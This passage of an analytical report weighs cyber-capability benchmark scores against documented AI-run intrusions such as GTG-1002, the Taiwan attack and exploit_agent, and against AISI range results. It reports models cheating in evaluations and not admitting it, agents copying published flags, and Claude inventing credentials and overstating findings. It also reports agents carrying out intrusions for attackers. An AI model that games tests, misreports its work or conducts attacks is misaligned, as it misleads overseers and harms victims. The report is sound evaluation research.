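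Their most serious complaint is that many tests involve only one machine. An agent in such a test never has to remember a password it found on one computer and realise, many steps later, that it opens another. Missotten and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the firm SmokeScreen, which found that intruders spend about 80% of their operational time moving between machines. The exact share may be wrong, since the study is a decade old and a company's own, but even if the true share were half as large, single-machine tests would leave out much of the work.

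Test builders know their tasks are narrow and often keep them that way for a reason. A challenge confined to one service measures one skill precisely, whereas an agent can fail in a simulated network for many reasons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls its own CTF-style collection a "narrow" suite. On this point, the two sides disagree more about how readers interpret the tests than about the tests themselves.

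### Answers that models remember or look up

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, could also make scores too high. An agent that can search the web may find published solutions even if they were not in its training data.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five contests that were still running, so that the agents could not have memorised the challenges. Separate accounts would have filled the public scoreboard with extra teams, while a shared account would have shown each agent which challenges the others had solved. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote software that kept a separate record for each agent but sent the contest server only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the organisers saw a single team.

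For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran the same agents on 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench, taken from contests held between 2017 and 2023. They used three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

| Model and scaffold | Live contests | Reused challenges |
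|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Average | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination solved at least twice as large a share of the reused challenges as of the live ones. But the live contests may have been harder. A website that tracks CTF contests gives the two sets broadly comparable weights, but each weight describes a whole contest and is a poor guide to individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

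They also ran an experiment that kept difficulty the same by using identical challenges. They told agents to rely on their own reasoning and not use any knowledge of a particular challenge from training. Across two models, the number of reused challenges solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which suggests that some of the original successes came from memory. It is hard to say how many, because a model can't reliably forget something on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate use of general knowledge.

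Access to the web had a larger effect. Agents using D-CIPHER solved 24.1% of the reused challenges with a search tool and 12.6% without it. In the logs, agents tried to use an existing solution 71 times, and copied the flag directly in 63 of those cases. Simply banning searches isn't a good solution, because it would limit agents unrealistically. Human players search all the time for background on a type of flaw.

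The three models ranked in the same order on live and reused challenges, so a contaminated test may still show which model is better even when its scores are too high. The doubling comes from older agents that solved few challenges of either kind, so it does not justify halving a 2026 model's score.

Private challenges are the best answer to contamination. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Irregular keeps the design of these tasks secret, so models are very unlikely to have read the solutions. Contamination probably raised many scores on public suites, but it can't explain the rapid rise on private ones.

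Keeping test tasks secret does not stop models from breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked. AISI says that its staff review transcripts by hand and that, to their knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated its published scores.

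### Larger token budgets

The argument that scores are too low starts with the token budget, the limit at which evaluators stop an attempt. Until late 2025, this limit usually mattered little because models would lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed when AISI and Irregular tested models released through November 2025.

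AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the record of earlier work and let the agent continue. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

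AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, a roughly logarithmic relationship. If the pattern continued, matching the gain between 10 million and 50 million tokens would require raising the budget to 250 million, and matching it again would require 1.25 billion. Tests with a low budget can therefore miss a lot of ability, but each further gain of the same size takes many more tokens than the last.

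So far the expense is small for anyone with a serious purpose. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of Irregular's attempts cost up to $20, though a few hard challenges came close to $100. Evaluators pay more because they have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable average, while an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is very high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes into attempts that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular both saw this curve on their difficult challenges. The lowest point marks roughly where extra tokens stop being good value, which is more informative than a score at an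 arbitrary limit.

AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate exact success rates and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It also notes that results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software tasks, suggest that the gains from large budgets may not extend to all software engineering.

A sceptic could reply that extra tokens mostly give the agent more tries, and that a failed try has no consequences in these tests. In a network with active defenders, one failed try might end the intrusion. This is a good reason to doubt that a score at 50 million tokens describes what a model could do against a guarded target. It doesn't make the lower score at 2.5 million tokens correct, though, because that limit is meant to keep tests affordable and comparable and is unrelated to when a defender would notice an attack.

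### How quickly the tests ran out

The other main reason to think that scores are too low is that models have caught up with the tests so quickly. Tasks in AISI's expert tier typically require at least ten years' experience.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, public (Irregular) | 10% in early 2024 | 82% in November 2025 |
| Hardest private tasks (Irregular) | Near zero until mid-2025 | About 60% in late 2025 |
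| Expert tasks (AISI) | No model could complete one before April 2025 | 73% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

A second AISI comparison gives Claude Mythos Preview a lower score on expert tasks, 68.6%, and puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The slightly older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.4% and 48.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap between the top two is within the margin of error.

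Neither account explains why Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6%. AISI averages only five attempts per task, so a new set of attempts could move the figure by a few points, as could a small change in the set of tasks. A newer version of the model is a less likely cause, because AISI found that the later version it received did better on cyber tests. By either figure, the model succeeded in most of its attempts at a tier of tasks that no model could complete a year earlier.

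By February 2026, every leading model could solve all of AISI's basic tasks, and GPT-5.5 later scored 99% on the tier just below expert, so there was almost nothing left to measure at those levels. In May 2026, AISI reported results on the six tasks in its narrow suite that it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

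The models succeed every time on the longest tasks, yet fail more than a quarter of the time on expert ones. This may be because the tasks they fail are not the ones that take people longest. AISI warns that some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI, and some that take people a long time are easy for it. With only six long tasks, chance could also have produced a set that suits the models.

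A suite this close to saturation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. AISI now says that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates on its narrow suite are too high to estimate how long a task the best models it tests can complete. It has turned to harder simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these in every completed run.

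Openly downloadable models have been months behind closed ones. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. AISI adds that the DeepSeek result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Someone who thinks the scores exaggerate can accept all of this but conclude that the tests became too easy because they were narrow. Irregular took a similar position in late 2025, even as it reported the rise on its own hard tasks. It found that models were good at tactics, such as choosing the next command, but much less reliable at keeping a long plan coherent, remembering a network's layout and abandoning a failed approach. Irregular was also wary of treating these weaknesses as permanent, and the 2026 range results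 suggest that this caution was justified.

### RAND's people and RAND's agents

Two studies by the research organisation RAND used the same challenges less than a year apart and got very different results. In the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers split people of various skill levels into two equal groups and gave one group access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups tried to complete three attack chains.

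The benefit from AI was generally too small or too uncertain to be statistically significant. Participants had eight hours, and some had a background in cybersecurity, but almost none could complete the harder chains with or without AI. When nearly everyone fails in both groups, a study has little power to detect a difference between them. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed for the sceptical view that models with high benchmark scores are of little use to attackers.

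In 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model run commands itself. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding. RAND concluded that attacks that had been out of reach for its participants were now possible for anyone who could install the software.

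In the later study, RAND used newer models and also let them act directly instead of advising a person through a chat window, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from better models. Some participants in the first study may have had good advice that they couldn't carry out. If so, the earlier finding partly reflected people's difficulty in using chatbots, and it underestimated what similar models could have done with tools. A group of people working with the newer models would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the later study didn't include one.

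The agent tests call for some caution because at least one agent had an easier start than a human participant would have had. RAND saw a model use progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. RAND reasonably treats this as a warning to organisations that clean up only partly after an attack.

The challenges had no active defenders. RAND points out that tests of attack alone also leave out the help AI gives defenders, so a large rise in attacking skill needn't mean an equal rise in successful attacks. RAND's result is strongest for the case it describes, an unskilled person attacking a system whose owner hasn't installed available security updates. It is much weaker evidence about a state agency, which already has people who could have solved RAND's challenges without AI.

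### Simple methods in real intrusions

Expert puzzles may also be too hard to set the right standard. A test of whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a complicated program measures a skill that many intruders never need. Missotten and colleagues note that intruders often get in with stolen passwords, phishing or flaws that are already public. When someone publishes code to exploit a known flaw, it appears a median of only two days after the flaw becomes public, according to a Carnegie Mellon study that they cite. Attackers can then use that code against organisations that have been slow to update.

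The work after entry can be routine as well. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention a leaked manual from Conti, a ransomware gang, whose instructions are mostly to install particular programs and run particular commands. Although they were sceptical about the benchmarks, they thought models could probably automate such tasks. State groups' work is often routine too, as Volt Typhoon's reliance on working accounts showed. A model that fails a quarter of expert puzzles might therefore already have most of the technical skill that a typical intrusion needs.

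The argument works well for entry and for crimes where almost any victim will do. It is less convincing for a long campaign, because Volt Typhoon's commands were often simple and the hard part was knowing when to run them and when to do nothing. Missotten and colleagues use the same facts to argue that tests should focus more on what happens after entry. If entry is easy and most of the work comes later, a high score for breaking into a single machine measures skill at the part of the job where intruders were least likely to need help.

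### The facts in dispute

The two readings can agree on every published score and still disagree about several matters of fact.

- **Whole attacks.** Those who think the scores are too high expect agents that do well on separate tasks to fail when each step depends on many earlier ones. Those who think the scores are too low expect larger budgets and better scaffolds to close most of that gap.
- **The cost of mistakes.** Extra tokens help an agent that can fail repeatedly without consequences. It is much less clear how far they help when active defenders can respond to a failed attempt.
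- **Untested skills.** Models may be worse at staying hidden and keeping access than at exploiting flaws, or they may be better. The few evasion challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues ran on one old model point towards better, but only over very short periods.
- **Time.** AISI's longest CTF-style task would take an expert about 12 hours and ends with a flag that confirms success. Success on such tasks might continue over months of work with no such confirmation, or it might fall away.
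- **Adoption.** Capable groups may use models throughout their campaigns, or they may use them mainly to speed up work that their own staff already do well.

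## The view that speed and scale can replace patience

A third view is that AI does not have to match the long human campaign, which both readings of the test scores treat as the standard. Human intruders have often stayed hidden for months because the work took them months. If AI agents can enter a network, find what they want and copy it in an afternoon, the owners may discover the theft only when it is over. The agents would not need to hide for long, so it would matter much less that the tests leave out persistence and stealth.

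### Speed and numbers

Mandiant reported a median dwell time, the time from intrusion to discovery, of 14 days for 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes breaches that took two to three hours. An attacker who finishes in three hours is done more than 13 days before the median discovery. This comparison somewhat overstates the attackers' advantage, because a fast and careless intrusion probably sets off more alarms than the intrusions in Mandiant's data.

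John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to move towards "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His example was a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. CyberInsider dates that operation to the second quarter of 2026.

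Scale helps by giving the attacker more chances. An agent that breaks into one target in ten will probably fail against a single organisation, but if it attacks 30, the chance that it gets into at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is generous, since an agent that is bad at something will be bad at it everywhere. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't mind which organisation it gets into. That is usually true of an extortion gang, but not of someone who wants one ministry's correspondence.

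Attackers can afford so many attempts because costs are low. Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the labour and skill a campaign needs while leaving the possible gains about the same, so attackers can profit from targets that weren't previously worth the effort. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also list cost and the number of simultaneous targets among the factors that lead attackers to adopt a tool. A model with a mediocre score could therefore still pose a serious risk when used by an attacker who doesn't need to breach any particular target.

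### What a quick theft cannot supply

The main problem with this view is that states often want lasting access more than any particular set of files. If Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, its access had to work on a date nobody could know in advance. The BRICKSTORM intruders read the email of particular people, and a one-time copy of a mailbox would miss later messages. A noisy theft also alerts the victim, who can then change passwords and plans.

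Someone who holds this view could answer that an attacker who can break in within hours can simply come back. That may be good enough for spying on a poorly protected organisation, but it is risky for sabotage because the owner may have fixed the weakness by the time the crisis comes. Sabotage can also require detailed knowledge of the target, which the intruders in Ukraine took about six months to acquire. Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts that a rushed operation will lose either control or effect.

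Some espionage requires only a single quick theft, though, because stolen personnel records and design documents stay valuable for years. The objection is therefore strong for sabotage and continuing surveillance, but much weaker for other espionage.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented early case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese and state-sponsored, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

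People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, which people then reviewed in five to twenty minutes.

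People therefore account for only about 3 to 5% of the working time in these two examples, while Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. The difference may come from work that the examples leave out, such as setting up the campaign and checking Claude's claims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that didn't work. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, checking these claims slowed the campaign. This limits the argument from speed, because an operation can't run much faster than people can confirm its results.

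Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack carried out "largely" without human intervention at scale. The word "largely" is needed because people approved the important steps. Anthropic also calls it the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets to collect intelligence. Irregular describes it as the first publicly known state-backed campaign with a leading model as a core operator.

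Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 through the group's sustained activity on its service, then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts. It gives no start date, so the campaign's full length is unknown. Because Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, it had a reason to present the attack as exceptional and under control. It also used the case to recommend AI for defence. But Anthropic had records of what the group asked Claude to do, which a victim would not have had.

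Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations once the initial campaigns had collected the intelligence it wanted. This supports the objection about lasting access, because the fast, automated part of the campaign apparently led into a slower one. Nobody has published how long the slower part lasted or whether AI had any role in it.

### Five groups in 2026

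Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These are the main hacking cases.

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Reach | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted; email stolen from at least 8 | None for any one victim |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; data or access gained at 3 or more | None for any one victim |
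| GTG-50014 | Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | One breach exposed about 200 customers of a software provider | About 3 hours to full control of one victim's cloud systems |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in one campaign | About 4 days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist, meaning a hacker with a political cause | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | A month |

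These groups relied on people to very different degrees. In the extortion and hacktivist cases, teams of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. In the Russian espionage case, a person made each targeting decision, although scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected data without human involvement. Across the cases, people mostly kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious compromises came from operations that a person directed at every step, so a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful.

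The hacktivist's record is the best evidence here for the argument from scale. One person got into a third of 42 targets and took data that included information on political party donors and members. But attacking many targets helps little when the attacker needs one particular thing that those targets don't have. GTG-50020's operator attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to access it failed.

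Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, summarises the report as showing that AI now does the work that used to set state-backed teams apart. This fairly describes the number of victims and the amount of work, but it doesn't establish that these operators could match the patience of a state campaign. A person who handles dozens of victims in parallel hasn't shown that they could stay hidden in one victim's network for a year.

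GTG-20006 comes closest to a long espionage campaign run by AI. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds intrusion. Its most frequent targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and it also stole from makers of drone components. The group used AI at every stage, including to keep access to accounts and replace tools that security products recognised. AI's speed therefore supported the group's persistence rather than replacing it. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group kept access to any victim.

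The Chinese-speaking group also planned for long campaigns. It kept records of targets and progress between sessions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped, and some of its collection and research continued while the operators were away. However, much of what it collected automatically was already public, and collecting public material unattended for months is far easier than staying inside a guarded network for that long.

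Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable cases and that they aren't typical of misuse. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so all of these groups used weaker ones. The company attributes this partly to its safeguards, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and it can't see what attackers do with other companies' models.

### Four days in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had attacked an Asian government the month before. Dream didn't name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's, and Taiwan then confirmed an attack.

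According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the operation ran for about four days in early July, in 12 waves, with up to eight agents at a time. The agents mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also caught seven of their own false findings, whereas the group in the 2025 campaign had needed people to check Claude's claims. If Dream's account is right, human checking had become much less of a bottleneck within a year.

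It is less clear how far the attack spread beyond these systems. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld reports that the agents only scanned those organisations for weaknesses, which would be much less serious than breaking into them.

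Accounts also differ on what people did. Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), which carries CNN's report, describes agents that decided what to do next without human intervention, and presents the case as the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. In the same article, Taiwan's digital ministry calls it a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), points out that someone still had to choose the target and set the objective. Lagonsin prefers "one of the first documented cases", which seems the safest wording. The 2025 campaign had already reached government agencies, so the Taiwan attack could be the first of its kind only if it was fully autonomous, and Taiwan's own description doesn't support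 that.

Dream's evidence was an online archive of 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace, which the company found while tracking other threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026). The files may well show how the agents divided their work, but Dream declined to share them with Reuters, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. The company also stands to gain commercially from alarm about AI attacks. It wrote that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed" while the cost of defence has not.

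The ministry agreed that the agents made the attack faster, cheaper and larger in scale. It has less to sell than Dream, though a victim also has reasons to stress how unusual an attack was. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that government monitoring detected the attack in July and that alerts to agencies began on July 20, about two weeks after the four days Dream described. The ministry didn't give the date of detection. If it was close to the date of the first alerts, the agents had finished well before anyone responded, which would fit the argument from speed.

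The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT adds that the agents in Taiwan had set up lasting access to government systems. The four-day operation may therefore have been the start of a longer one that the government interrupted.

### The tool that Google calls exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google reported an attack that it believes was the first to run without human involvement at any stage. The claim comes from *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report that Google Threat Intelligence Group writes with Mandiant. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that researchers named exploit_agent. The system found ways to attack widely used software and carried out the attacks automatically. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that it relied on flaws that already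 had fixes, so its victims were organisations that had been slow to update.

Google's standard for "first" is the strictest of the three because it requires that the system attack without human approval. Somebody still built the system and prepared it for use. Otto mentions a configuration file with Russian-language instructions for whoever ran it, so the system worked without people only once it was running.

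A month after Dream's announcement about Taiwan, Google had still not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Either Google didn't consider the Taiwan attack fully autonomous, or it was counting only attacks its own investigators had seen. Reports of "firsts" differ in what they cover, so adding them up is a poor way to measure the pace of progress.

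Google's researchers found victims' data on a server the attackers had used to prepare their operation. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto doesn't give the number of successful breaches or how long they took, so the case is good evidence of automation but shows little about how often it worked. Google sells security services as well as AI models, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously.

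Such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave "noisy forensic traces" even when they succeed. That may not trouble someone who attacks large numbers of websites and can tolerate losing access to most of them, but the same traces could end an operation inside an embassy's email system.

### Other short intrusions

Dekel and Fakterman (2026) reached a similar result about noise in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. They work for Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells products for detecting such attacks. They tracked campaigns in which attackers assigned autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools and left distinct traces of how they operated.

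Microsoft investigated an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker used an AI framework. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the operation was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recorded command and soon reached several more servers. A person may have been guiding the operation. It took a few hours from the first recorded activity to containment, though Microsoft cautions that this excludes any earlier preparation.

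Defenders in that case responded about as fast as anyone could reasonably expect. The attacker still reached customer data within a few minutes, which supports the argument from speed. But the defenders removed the attacker before it could keep its access, and this supports the objection.

Trend Micro, another security company, describes a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. An AI agent supported the group from first entry to movement through the networks, and in some cases the group stole the data it wanted. These details come from leaked conversations. "Supported" is a weaker claim than Dream or Google makes, so people may have run this campaign with help from a very capable AI assistant.

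Otto also mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The agent didn't appear to be aiming at particular targets, so the incident is some evidence of what agents can do, but not of whether an attacker can use speed in place of patience.

### What the attackers gained from speed

The recorded cases make the view convincing when the goal is theft. Attackers with different motives and levels of skill took large amounts of data within hours or days, and in Taiwan the first alerts apparently came too late to prevent the theft. The victims often had ordinary weaknesses, and Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on a wholly new technique. This suggests that speed helps most against organisations that a patient human team could also have broken into.

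The cases give much less support to the idea that attackers no longer need patience. Both groups that Anthropic links to states wanted lasting access. GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams, and GTG-20006 used AI to maintain access it already had. Speed let them finish the early stages sooner or cover more victims, and they then continued with the kind of work that states did before AI.

None of these intrusions ended in sabotage. The closest case was the breach of an energy company by ShinyHunters affiliates, who claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in people's homes. They made the claim while trying to extort money, and Anthropic doesn't report that they ever did so. These cases therefore don't support applying the view to an operation like the blackout in Ukraine.

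The view also makes short tests seem more relevant. A three-hour attack is much closer in length to AISI's 20-hour simulated network than to an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Such a test may be a reasonable guide to fast data theft even if it is a poor guide to a state campaign. However, the test gives the agent one prepared target, while an attacker working at scale can abandon difficult targets, so the score could underestimate how well an extortion gang would do. It could also overestimate the success of a spy who has no choice of victim.

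### Which intrusions become known

No one has published a case of AI agents running a quiet intrusion for months with little human help. This doesn't show that agents can't do it, because the known cases all came to light in ways that favour the discovery of fast, noisy or careless operations.

| Intrusion | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|
| The 2025 espionage campaign | Sustained heavy use of Claude, which Anthropic could see |
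| The groups in Anthropic's 2026 report | Misuse of accounts or stolen access on Anthropic's service |
| Taiwan | The government's monitoring, and separately an archive of the attackers' files |
| exploit_agent | Data on a server used by the attackers |
| The internet provider | Activity that defenders contained within hours |
| Mexico | Leaked conversations |

A careful intelligence service would avoid most of these mistakes. It wouldn't leave its working files in an online archive, and it could run an openly downloadable model on its own machines, where no AI company could monitor its use. A group that used commercial models could divide its work among several providers. Irregular warns that each provider would then see only a fragment of the campaign, which might look like legitimate security work.

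AI companies do see a great deal of misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and staff investigations. Unlike an incident responder, the company can also see attempts that failed, so it could report that GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a handful. But it can't see what attackers do with another company's model. Decipher cites a November 2026 FBI alert about ARTEX, a fast-spreading attack framework, in which investigators found that Chinese models were the most common choice.

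Successful AI-run campaigns may also be too recent to have been discovered. One that began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed GTG-1002, and stayed hidden for the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days would have been discovered only in mid-October 2026. One that began on New Year's Day 2026 would remain hidden until late January 2027. Models have improved so much over this period that the campaigns most likely to succeed would also be the most recent, which defenders have had the least time to find.

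Half of the espionage intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 were detected within 122 days. If many groups had started quiet, AI-run campaigns early in 2026, investigators would probably have found some by December. The absence of a known case is therefore moderate evidence against many such campaigns, but very weak evidence against a few run by the most capable states. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd made the same point about Taiwan when he told SecureWorld that it was only "the first one we've heard about."

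Publicity may skew the known cases in the opposite direction. A security company gets more attention for a "first" than for an ordinary break-in with some automation. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google's description of a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed." The published record may therefore exaggerate how autonomous the noisy attacks were and omit quiet ones.

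Investigators might also find a quiet AI-run campaign without recognising that an AI ran it. Dream had the attackers' files and Anthropic had records of their requests, but a victim's logs mainly record which accounts and machines someone used. An agent that worked slowly and only during office hours could look much like a person. The distinct traces that Dekel and Fakterman describe may help defenders tell the difference, but they come from campaigns that investigators had already found.

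## Whether skill at single tasks carries over to whole attacks

Reports of real attacks show that AI agents can sometimes complete many stages in a row, but the reports are a poor guide to how often agents fail along the way, because most failures never become public. Researchers can measure the failure rate in a cyber range by running the same agent repeatedly, each time on a fresh copy of the same network. Several results published in 2026 test whether agents that do well on separate tasks fail at long attacks, as the sceptics expect.

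### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and an agent's chance of success at each step is p, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Its chance of completing the attack is then p³².

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Small differences near the top of a single-task test can therefore become large differences over a whole attack. The company depthfirst treats the gap between 90% and 95% on CyberGym as noise, but if those were success rates per step, an agent at 90% would complete one attack in 29 and an agent at 95% would complete one in five. Even at 99% per step, an agent would fail more than a quarter of its attacks.

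Steps in a real attack aren't independent, though, and this can help the agent. An agent that notices a failure can try again. If it gets one more try at each step with the same odds, a 95% success rate becomes 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. A network may also have several routes to the same machine, so an agent that fails on one can try another.

Dependence between steps can also make an attack less likely to succeed. An agent might overlook a password that it needs 20 steps later, or misunderstand how the network fits together and base its plan on the mistake. Retrying the later step won't help, because the agent made the error in an earlier step that seemed to succeed. Some errors can't be undone, such as crashing the only machine that leads further into the network. If each step carries a 1% risk of such an error, the agent will complete at most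 72% of its attacks, however many times it can retry everything else.

The steps also differ in difficulty. An agent that does 31 steps perfectly but can't do the remaining one will always fail unless it finds a way around that step. A whole-attack score therefore reflects both skill at each step and the ability to notice and recover from mistakes. Single-task scores mostly leave out that ability.

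### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's ranges provide the longest record of agents attempting whole attacks. "The Last Ones", a 32-step range, imitates what AISI calls a small, weakly defended company network, and its builders left a route through it for the agent to find. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

The 2026 paper on these ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of "The Last Ones" on average and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run by any model reached 22 steps. On "Cooling Tower", the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past three.

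AISI estimates that the 22 steps the best agent completed would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. The other ten would take 8 hours, or about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each completed step. The agent may have stopped because the work became harder, because its earlier mistakes hindered it, or both. These averages are rough, since AISI has also published an estimate of 20 hours for the range.

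In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of the model.

| Model | "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | "Cooling Tower" (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best run by the seven earlier models | 22 steps | 3 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
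| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The figure for the first checkpoint comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the others come from AISI. The rise from three completions to six could be partly luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete six or more of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and three or fewer about as often. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

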